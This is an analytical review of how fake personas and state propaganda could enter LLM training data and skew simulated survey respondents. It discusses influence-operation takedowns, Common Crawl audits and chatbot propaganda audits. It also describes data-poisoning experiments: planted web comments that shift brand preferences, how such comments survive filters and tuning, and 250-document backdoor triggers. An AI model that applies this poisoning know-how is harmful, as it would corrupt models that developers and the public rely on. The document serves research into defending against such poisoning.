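AI companies see a different part of an operation because its operators send them the instructions for writing posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. In the campaign against data centres, the operators wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments about electricity costs. The comments argued that data centres and AI were making ordinary households pay more for electricity. Accounts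 that were probably fake then posted the comments on X with links to genuine news stories.

OpenAI says in general terms that the operators posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds. Its more detailed list, which includes Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors, comes from a separate task, in which the operators wrote to a YouTuber and encouraged a former Chinese police officer living in the US to criticise American policy. OpenAI does not say that invented mothers and students complained about data centres.

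The report does not specify whether the data-centre comments mentioned a group such as mothers or students. If they did not, a model trained on them would learn little about those groups. The opinion was not new either, since OpenAI writes that the campaign exploited existing public concerns about energy prices.

OpenAI shows examples of the posts as screenshots but gives no total. It also gives no total for the other campaign, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy, although the operators often requested large batches of short, colloquial comments. OpenAI has a stake in the subject because it depends on data centres, and a related network on X had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. This doesn't give much reason to doubt that the campaigns existed, but it may help explain why such small ones received their own report.

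Some operations invent professionals instead of ordinary members of the public. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian campaign that used seven fake Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that real media outlets published nearly 100 articles under the false bylines. Those articles seem more likely to reach a training corpus than replies on X, but they are weaker evidence about public opinion because few surveys ask what Western journalists think. The campaign also posted comments in bulk, which would be more relevant here if the commenters claimed to be ordinary citizens.

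Russian operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the local staff seem to have done genuine research without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a case from August in which a think tank listed researchers who say it had no right to claim them. It is hard to say which text is fake in such operations. The staff in Latin America were real people, but the organisation publishing their work lied about who controlled it.

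### What X's location labels add

Takedown reports leave out accounts that nobody has removed. Some of these became easier to find in November 2025, when X introduced an "About this account" panel. According to Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), the panel shows where an account appears to be based, when it joined and whether its username has changed.

Users soon found popular pro-Trump accounts that appeared to be in South Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe. *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA* (Ortutay, 2025) describes one with more than 580,000 followers that gave its location as Mar-a-Lago, though X placed it in Eastern Europe. The owners may simply have wanted money. *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (Axios, 2025) points out that X shares revenue with large accounts.

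A more systematic study, *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026), compared 4,100 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the US but appeared to be elsewhere with 4,100 whose claims matched X's label. In the seven weeks before the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted more misleading content, more scams and more about cryptocurrency, but not significantly more left-leaning or right-leaning material. The early news stories may have differed because reporters concentrated on popular accounts, while the mismatched accounts in the study tended to have fewer followers.

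This is mildly reassuring for silicon samples, since accounts that copy the usual mix of opinions add little error. But the study measured general political leaning, not opinions on particular issues. It also compared the accounts with other politically engaged X users, who are not typical of the public.

A mismatch doesn't prove that someone is lying. Canada and the United Kingdom were among the most common locations, and some of those users may be Americans who have moved. A VPN, which routes a connection through another place, can also give X the wrong location. Chuai and colleagues warn that their sample can't be used to estimate how common mismatches are, because they deliberately chose two groups of equal size and their starting data came partly from discussions of misinformation.

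After the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts reduced their posting by 13.1% relative to the others. The labels did not remove any posts, and X had suspended only 125 of the 4,100 accounts when the researchers checked, so nearly everything these accounts wrote probably stayed on the platform unless their owners deleted it.

### What the reports cannot show

The number of accounts in a takedown does not reliably indicate how much text they produced. The IRA's 54 news feed accounts posted almost as many English-language tweets as its 617 right troll accounts, and over a quarter of the accounts on the congressional list posted nothing in the period that Linvill and Warren studied. Even a full word count would not show what share of the text attributed to a group is fake, because a company that removes a network has little reason to estimate how much the group's genuine members wrote.

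Takedown reports also cover only the operations that somebody caught. Investigators found the 2025 network on X partly through shared creation dates and reused pictures, so a more careful operator might have escaped. OpenAI mainly catches people who use its own products. In the same report on Chinese campaigns, it notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises open-weight models that operators run on their own computers. Using those models would leave no trace in OpenAI's logs. A rise in takedowns could mean more fake personas, better detection or more reporting.

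Few companies release the text of the posts in bulk. Freelon and colleagues called Twitter's 2018 release unprecedented, but even then Twitter hid most of the names. Without the posts, outsiders can't measure the personas' opinions or search a training corpus for the text. Companies could partly fix this by giving vetted researchers the full text and profile information.

Takedown reports usually measure an operation's success by how far it spreads. OpenAI placed its Chinese cases in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates that spread, because it found activity on one platform and no sign of wider pickup. Most of the posts had little or no visible engagement. That is good evidence that they persuaded few people, but weak evidence about their effect on a language model. A crawler can copy a comment that nobody has read, and in pretraining that comment counts the same as a popular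 one.

Engagement can still matter indirectly, because GPT-3's developers used Reddit votes to select some of its training pages, and people quote popular posts elsewhere. In the data that Freelon and colleagues analysed, 73.1% of the tweets from supposed Black activists were retweeted at least once, the highest proportion of any account type. Other IRA accounts supplied only 0.155% of those retweets, so the IRA did not produce most of them itself. These personas' tweets may therefore have been copied more often, on average, than the right trolls' tweets.

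Even a large network may have no effect. Replies on X cannot enter a public crawl if the crawler can't open them, however many accounts post them. None of the reports or studies discussed here checked whether the text had reached a training corpus. This is easier to check for operations that publish on their own websites, such as Pravda, Doppelgänger and Glassbridge, because researchers can search Common Crawl for their domain names.

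## An audit of propaganda sites in Common Crawl

In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*. The lab searched Common Crawl for pages from Russian and Chinese propaganda sites, then tested whether a large language model could recite any of them. Publishing articles on these sites did not require fake personas, but the audit is still useful here because a fake persona's comment has to get past similar crawlers and filters.

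### The search and the recitation test

Anyone can query Common Crawl's index through Athena, an Amazon database service. DFRLab mainly looked for articles from Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that mostly translate and republish material from other sources. CheckFirst, a Finnish company, maintains a public dashboard of the network's output, which gave DFRLab a large sample to search for.

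A page in the archive may not end up in a model's training data, so DFRLab also tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta base model whose training text ends in December 2023. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the article's own words. Instruction-tuned chatbots suit this test poorly because their later training hides much of what the underlying model would write.

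| Source | What Common Crawl had saved | Recitation by Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No proper test possible, since most articles are too recent |
| One article from RT, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's news site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | None |
| Glassbridge's news sites | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | None, apart from press releases |

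The evidence on Pravda, then, shows only that its articles are in the archive. Their number has grown dramatically, which DFRLab attributes partly to the site's sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find them. But each release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up 20 pages per million.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reported a far larger number, nearly 2 million Pravda documents for 2024 alone. Most of them are probably unrelated to the network. He counted 879,992 for 2020, but the network launched in April 2022, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. About 68% of the non-English documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and both languages have established newspapers with "Pravda" (truth) in their names. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. He was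 alarmed to find the pages more often in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered Nvidia dataset, than in the low-quality part, but this would be expected if many came from real newspapers.

The article Llama reproduced came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster that publishes under its own name. The article repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The site DFRLab tested from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, was "Reliable Russian News".

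The pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names, load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved the pages without their text.

The press releases on Glassbridge's domains load without JavaScript, and Llama reproduced one almost word for word. The release advertised an Iraq War documentary by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. DFRLab credits its image of the release to PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes announcements to many websites, so Llama may well have learned the text from somewhere other than Glassbridge.

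### What a recited article shows

If a model recites a long passage, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training text. A model that samples tokens from its predicted probabilities, and gives each correct token a probability of 50%, would produce 100 correct tokens in a row about once in 10³⁰ attempts. At 99% per token, it would succeed 37% of the time. A model is rarely that certain about ordinary prose unless it has seen the passage, usually more than once.

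The same arithmetic makes a failed test hard to interpret. A model that gives each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce all 100 tokens only once in about 38,000 attempts, even though it had learned a lot about the article. Always choosing the most probable token would work better, but one early mistake can still make the rest of the text differ from the article.

DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that archiving a text does not guarantee that a model will be trained on it. This is true, but the result doesn't prove it. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have been trained on them and learned the claims without memorizing the wording. DFRLab doesn't report how many articles it tried or any comparison with ordinary news, so it is hard to say how unusual either the success or the failure was.

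Reciting the RT article also doesn't show that the article changed Llama's answers. Given the first sentence, Llama may simply continue the document, and it could still call the story false when asked about it. To test for an effect, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the article.

DFRLab nevertheless writes that training data "has already been compromised". This is true in a narrow sense, because text from two state broadcasters almost certainly reached one model. DFRLab also predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but its own caveats weaken that prediction. It acknowledges that developers filter what they take from Common Crawl and that Llama 3.1 is too old to have learned most of Pravda's output. It also cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to compromise a model, but that experiment taught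 the model to respond to a hidden trigger, which is different from shifting an opinion.

The problem persists in newer models. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote a 2026 *Nature* study of state media in training data, found that current models complete phrases from such media substantially more often than models from 2023 and 2024 did.

The Glassbridge result may be the most informative for fake personas, because many comment sections also load by JavaScript. A crawler like Common Crawl's could save a news article and miss every comment below it. DFRLab's recommendation that developers audit archives and filter out harmful material is less helpful here. This is fairly easy when an operation owns its domains, but fake personas post on Reddit, X and newspaper sites, where blocking the domain would also remove real people's posts.

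The recitation test would also need some adapting. The Internet Research Agency's tweets are old enough for Llama 3.1 to have seen them, but a tweet has only a few dozen tokens, and real activists also used many of the trolls' phrases.

### State media in filtered text

DFRLab searched a raw archive, while Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training corpora whose makers had filtered Common Crawl for quality. They extracted 118 million articles from the websites of state media, which included both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

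In English, state media accounted for only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each crawl. In some smaller languages the share was much higher:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
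| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur figure is high partly because there is so little Uyghur text. Common Crawl has about 30,000 Uyghur pages, fewer than its English Pravda articles. Roughly a tenth of the Uyghur pages came from outlets that the researchers could label as government-controlled, and the other Uyghur state media pages had no label. Russia produces far more state media, but it makes up a smaller share of Russian text because there are so many ordinary Russian websites.

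Within English state media, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues trace the latest jump, from late 2024, mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, similarly reports that leading newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China is free. Some of the rise depends on how outlets are labeled. The researchers applied the 2025 classification, which counts Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled, to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

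The dataset also suggests how one article could appear in training data often enough for a model to recite it. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because its developers found that models trained on fully deduplicated text performed worse. When Li and colleagues counted each web address once, the English part of their dataset shrank from 79 million articles to 21 million, so articles appeared almost four times on average. The RT article may have been repeated in a similar way, although Meta uses its own software to remove duplicates.

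When a model is surveyed in Uyghur, much of what it has learned about how people discuss politics in that language might come from controlled outlets. Looking for fake accounts would not reveal the resulting error. A news story that quotes an invented citizen praising the government is closer to a fake persona, but the dataset does not identify such quotations.

### Why chatbots repeat propaganda

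Chatbots sometimes cite Pravda's pages and repeat its claims, and researchers disagree about why. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports a test of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in about a third of their answers. They identified the claims as disinformation in another 48.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

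Sadeghi and Blachez blame deliberate seeding, in which propagandists publish for crawlers and search engines instead of human readers. Their evidence includes a talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that spreading their narratives could "change worldwide AI".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offered another explanation. A data void is a topic on which reputable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else there is. The team ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, and collected 416 responses. Only 21 supported disinformation, and 34 cited Pravda.

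Of those 34 citations, 14 came in answers to NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 in answers to prompts the team wrote to match obscure Pravda stories. Prompts about claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked produced almost none. The researchers argue that if seeding had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They call their study preliminary, and it used only 13 prompts.

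Later audits support them on one point: the choice of questions largely determines the result. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used topics with little or no mainstream coverage. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 responses.

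| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims that Pravda had spread | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Broad and obscure Kremlin claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | Recent false stories from three states | About 25% failed to debunk the story clearly |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
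| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes on Ukraine | Under 10% aligned with the propaganda |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because an answer can repeat a claim without endorsing it. In GDI's test, 28% of Claude's answers that repeated the claim presented it as true, as did 48% of Mistral's, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Still, the gap between GDI's figures and Greene and Shapiro's is too wide for definitions alone to explain.

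The two explanations are compatible, because the operators' seeding is most likely to work in a data void. GDI gives the example of a Russian claim to have captured Volnoye, in Ukraine. GDI says the capture never happened, so no mainstream outlet had reported it, and the chatbots found mainly Russian accounts. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them.

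We can't learn much about training from either explanation, because a chatbot that cites a page has usually found it through a search. Alyukov and colleagues therefore make a stronger case that seeding has failed in search results than that it has failed in training text. Web access clearly affects accuracy. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false information in NewsGuard's tests doubled within a year, after companies had connected their chatbots to the web and made them refuse fewer questions.

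### Simulated respondents that search the web

The missing-sources explanation is more useful for a silicon sample that uses live search, because the result depends on which pages the search finds, whatever their publishers intended. A search about presidential approval will find plenty of polls and news, but a search about what Hmong voters in Wisconsin think of a county water levy may find almost nothing. A few posts by fake personas could then make up much of the text the model is given.

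Social media posts do get into chatbots' answers. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on the Russian platform VK.

In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues gave four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, articles to read and then asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Wikipedia articles moved the answers closer to Wikipedia's own position in seven of eight comparisons. State media moved the answers away from Wikipedia's position in eight of sixteen comparisons and closer to it in only two.

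The researchers also measured how much a model's agreement with Wikipedia varied between the languages of the rival claimants. This variation grew most when the model was given only one country's state media, especially the English-language articles meant for foreigners. Pooling articles from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent across languages, though not more accurate. The experiment shows that the articles a model is given can change its answer about a border, but it is only indirect evidence about simulated surveys because it did not use persona prompts or ask for opinions.

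The reassuring results for chatbots don't apply well to simulated respondents. In NPR's test, a chatbot did well if it corrected a false story, but a simulated respondent should answer as a member of the public would, mistakes included. If real members of the group have read the propaganda, the simulated answers should reflect its influence. Those answers become inaccurate when they reflect propaganda the real group never saw, or reflect it much more strongly than the real group's answers do.

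A larger sample would not reduce the error caused by a planted post, because many simulated respondents may find the same post. Suppose 30% of a group's simulated respondents retrieve it, and reading it raises their probability of supporting a policy from 40% to 60%. The estimate for the group rises by 0.3 × 20, or 6 percentage points, whether there are 100 simulated respondents or 100,000.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough either. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the search returned at least one of them for only 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. But Claude still agreed with the false claims about as often (10 times with the list and 13 without), possibly because other sites carried the same claims. A test this small could easily miss a moderate effect, though.

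Researchers who want to use live search should save every page that the model retrieves. Citations are not enough, because GDI found that one of Claude's two search methods produced none. Researchers should also run the same persona prompts with search turned off, several times in each condition. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

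## An experiment with planted web comments

Fake personas mostly write in forums, replies and comment sections on other people's sites, so searching Common Crawl for propaganda domains will not find them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came closest to testing what happens to such text. They estimated how often a comment under a web page would end up in a training corpus, then trained small models on text that included planted comments and measured how the models' preferences changed. The comments praised one brand over another but included nothing about who had written them, and the researchers posted none of them on real websites.

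### From a comment section to a corpus

The estimate is a product of three proportions:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

To estimate the share of web pages that carry comments, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and detected a comment system on 3.4% of them. They also took saved pages, replaced the real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran Resiliparse, a common text extraction program. The planted comment remained in the extracted text in 71.9% of cases.

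The third proportion is the share of pages that survive filtering. The team used the filters from Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its open Olmo 3 models. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. The language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% of the original pages. Much of the loss comes from the language filter, which removes pages that aren't in English, so a comment on an English-language page would have a better than 5.5% chance of getting through.

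The 0.13% is therefore a simulated probability that a comment aimed at a random crawled page would reach the finished corpus. The team did not search any real corpus for planted text. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison is a bit misleading because Wikipedia's articles are already in the corpus, whereas someone would have to comment on every page with a comment section to reach 0.13%.

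For fake personas, the first proportion matters less, because their operators choose pages that accept comments. Once a comment is on such a page and a crawler has saved it, the estimated chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. That figure mostly describes blogs and small sites, because WordPress, a popular system for running them, was on 85.2% of the pages with comments, and its comments usually sit in the part of the page that Common Crawl can read. The researchers' list of comment platforms doesn't include X or Reddit, where the best-documented fake personas posted. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators or spam protection, and it includes every page with a comment system, even though fewer than a quarter accepted comments without an account.

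Most ordinary pages are also filtered out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models, states that the rules and the language filter together kept 15.4% of 252.6 billion documents. The corresponding figure for pages with planted comments was 11.6% (0.288 × 0.404). These filters evaluate the whole page, so a comment's survival depends largely on the page around it. Having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which the researchers treat as much the same as 5.5%.

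A filter for duplicate documents made no difference either, presumably because each comment was on a different page. The Olmo 3 developers also remove repeated passages within documents, but only those of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words.

Other developers' filters could give quite different results. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extraction programs on the same web pages and then filtered the results in the same way. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one program. Developers also treat comments differently. *SWEb* (2024) describes a Scandinavian corpus whose makers deliberately kept comments on blogs and articles, and Trafilatura, a widely used extraction program, includes comments by default.

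Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 pages containing planted comments in the style of Wikipedia. The claim that one brand was better survived in 65.3% of the pages. Such a rewrite might well keep a fake persona's opinion but drop the words "as a nurse in Ohio", so the opinion would no longer be linked to the group. The experiment did not test this because the planted comments contained no such descriptions.

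### What the planted text did to base models

For the training experiment, the team built models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards. Each poisoned model learned from web text containing planted comments that favored one company over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. These shares of tokens aren't comparable with the 0.13% above, which is a chance per crawled page. A planted comment was also much shorter than a typical page in Dolma 3, which has about 840 tokens.

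The researchers wrote 60 questions with answers for each pair of rivals. They planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. In the test, they compared the probability that the model gave to an answer favouring the promoted brand with the probability of the same answer with the two names swapped. A score of 50% means no overall preference. For the largest model, the scores averaged over the three pairs were:

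| Planted share of tokens | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The base model's preference rose by 19 points at the highest dose. A dose of just 0.001% of tokens raised it by 11 points, while increasing the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing.

At 0.001%, the effect was much larger in big models than in small ones. It would be natural to conclude that big models are more easily influenced, but they also read more planted text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant about eleven times as much planted text for the 709-million-parameter model as for the 65-million one. Matching the models by the amount of planted text instead gives a different picture:

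| Planted tokens, approximate | Model | Dose | Rise in base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In this experiment, the amount of planted text predicts the effect better than its share of the corpus does. If comments average roughly 50 tokens, 260,000 tokens is about 5,000 comments. The network that Alethea found on X posted that many in two weeks, but they didn't all support one opinion, and there's no evidence that they reached a training corpus.

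This result may not apply directly to political opinion. The web probably contains few direct comparisons of Citroen and Renault, so the planted comments had little competition. The clean models' scores, all close to 50%, are consistent with this. A planted view of a president would compete with far more genuine text. Familiar subjects may still be vulnerable, however. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which trained existing models further on false statements, found larger shifts for common facts than for specialised ones.

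Second, the planted text was extremely repetitive. It contained only 40 distinct questions and answers, so the largest model at the highest dose must have been trained on each one about 26,000 times. The model did apply the preference to questions it hadn't been trained on, so it learned more than the exact wording. But fake personas online disagree with each other and write about other subjects, as the accounts on X did, and this experiment doesn't show how much that would weaken the effect.

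### What remained after instruction tuning

The team then tuned the models on examples of chat and safe behaviour that contained no planted text. In the largest model, the 19-point effect of the highest dose shrank to less than 3 points, about 14% of its original size. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. The dose also mattered little after tuning, with the largest model scoring between 53.6% and 54.6% at all three doses.

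The effect that remained after tuning also depended on the form of the planted text. The scores above come from comments laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which people rarely post under articles. The team also tried comments marked only "Q" and "A", and comments with no labels, which look most like ordinary web text. At the highest dose, all three forms raised the largest base model's score by 18 to 19 points. After tuning, the effect of the unlabelled comments was −0.3 points, compared with 2.2 and 2.6 for the labelled forms. The labels may have helped the model connect the planted text with the chat format used in the final test.

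The remaining 2 or 3 points are uncertain because the test had only 20 questions per pair of rivals and the researchers give no margins of error. But a small lasting effect seems more likely than none, since all 15 combinations of model size and dose in the user-and-assistant format scored above the clean model after tuning. These aren't 15 independent results, because models of the same size were compared with the same clean model. The two largest models showed no sign of a lasting effect from unlabelled text.

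An earlier experiment suggests that tuning doesn't always work this well. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) introduced the brand test that Graf and colleagues borrowed. The researchers planted 50 product preferences and 50 factual errors, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, in the training data of models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted conversations made up 0.1% of the training tokens. After two stages of tuning, the models still consistently favoured the planted answers.

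A larger number of planted tokens can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, so each of their 100 comparisons got about a million planted tokens. In the largest model of the later study, a single pair of rivals got 52 million. The two teams used different tuning examples, which may be the reason, but neither team tested this by varying them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a hidden trigger, a phrase that sets off a planted behaviour, survived several stages of clean tuning and worked more often in larger models. Planted text therefore doesn't necessarily fade more in larger models, but Hu and colleagues call it an open question whether behaviours that don't depend on a memorized string would last as well.

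### From brands to simulated respondents

These results should most concern researchers who prefer base models for simulating opinion, because the base models kept the planted preference at every size and dose. Argyle and colleagues used a base model, GPT-3, in the original silicon sample, and they read its answers from the probabilities of competing words, which is close to how the brand test works. The effects were small after tuning, which is somewhat reassuring for users of tuned models, although commercial models are far larger and go through much more elaborate tuning.

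However, the experiment measured the model's preference between brands, not a group's opinion, and the model had not been told whom to answer as. If planted comments spread a political opinion in the same way, they might shift every simulated group's answers and therefore the topline. A fake persona could have a narrower effect, changing only the answers of the group it claims to belong to. That is probably harder, because the model must learn who holds the opinion as well as the opinion itself.

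The experiment did not include persona prompts, and their effect on a tuned model is hard to predict. An assistant told to answer like a member of the public may produce text more like the web comments in its pretraining data. If tuning only hid a planted opinion, a persona prompt might bring it back. Or the opinion might be too weak to notice next to everything else the model has learned about the group.

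A modest extension of the experiment could settle this. Researchers could plant comments in which supposed retired teachers oppose a tax, then have the model answer questions about the tax as a retired teacher, as a nurse and with no persona. If only the teacher's answers changed, the model would have learned a false group opinion, whereas a change in all three would mean it had learned a general one. The training would be manageable, since the largest model took about nine hours to train on four servers.

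### Why 250 documents can implant a trigger

The 250-document experiment that DFRLab cited seems to imply that far less text would be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. Each planted document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens.

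With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the trigger didn't work reliably. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

This doesn't show that 250 posts can shift a model's opinions. Ordinary text hardly ever contains such a trigger, so the planted documents are almost the only evidence about what comes after it, whereas fake posts about a group's opinion are usually mixed with real ones. In the earlier example, 30% of retirees support a tax. Suppose 250 fake posts all support it. If real retirees have written 1,000 posts about the tax, apparent support rises by 250/1,250 × 70, or 14 points. If they have written 100,000,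 it rises by less than 0.2 points. These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that the model copies the frequencies in its training text.

The documents were also much longer than most posts, averaging 1,680 tokens. At 50 tokens each, 250 comments would total 12,500 tokens. The smallest amount in the brand experiment, which moved a 65-million-parameter base model by 3 points, was more than twice that. Graf and colleagues nevertheless use 250 pages as a benchmark when they discuss how feasible it would be to poison a corpus through comments. The number is reasonable for a trigger, if the planted text is long enough, but we can infer little from it about brand preferences and still less about public opinion.

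Souly and colleagues describe their triggers as a "narrow subset of backdoors" and did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic tuning. In a separate test, a trigger that made the model switch from English to German became less reliable as training continued on clean text. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours.

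The result may be more relevant to very narrow personas. If almost nobody in a small community has written about a local dispute, a prompt that asks a persona from that community about the dispute would resemble a trigger, because there would be little genuine text to outweigh a few planted posts. Even then, the model might base its answer on text about similar people and disputes instead of the planted posts, which it couldn't do with a meaningless trigger phrase.

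## Do a model's opinions follow its training text?

Graf and colleagues wrote their planted comments for an experiment, and their models were very small. Slanted text that already exists on the web is more varied, and it is mixed with everything else a developer collects. Three recent studies examine such text. In one, researchers searched a training corpus for material from the Chinese state and then trained a model on it. In the other two, researchers compared the political leaning of whole corpora with the answers of finished models.

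### Government scripts on ordinary websites

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies on whether a government's control of the press affects language models. The team began with two collections of Chinese text. The first held about 530,000 newspaper articles that some of the researchers had earlier traced to scripts from the central government. Both commercial and party newspapers had printed these articles, so readers could not always tell that the government had written them. The second held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

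The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has 189 million documents. To compare two documents, they measured how much their five-word sequences overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants then checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

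About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer owned two of the ten domains with the most matches. The matches outside government and news sites probably help explain why the 1.64% rate is so much higher than the 0.2% of Mandarin pages that Li and colleagues found on state media's own websites, although the two teams used different corpora and definitions. A blocklist of state outlets would miss most of the text that Waight and colleagues found.

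The matching pages usually shared only a section with a state article rather than reprinting it. The researchers think these matches come more often from standard official wording spreading across the Chinese internet than from newspapers carrying the scripts. The 1.64% is therefore a better measure of the reach of official language than of the number of propaganda articles. The paper also reports that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but it identified the matches by copied text and the Wikipedia documents by web address. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

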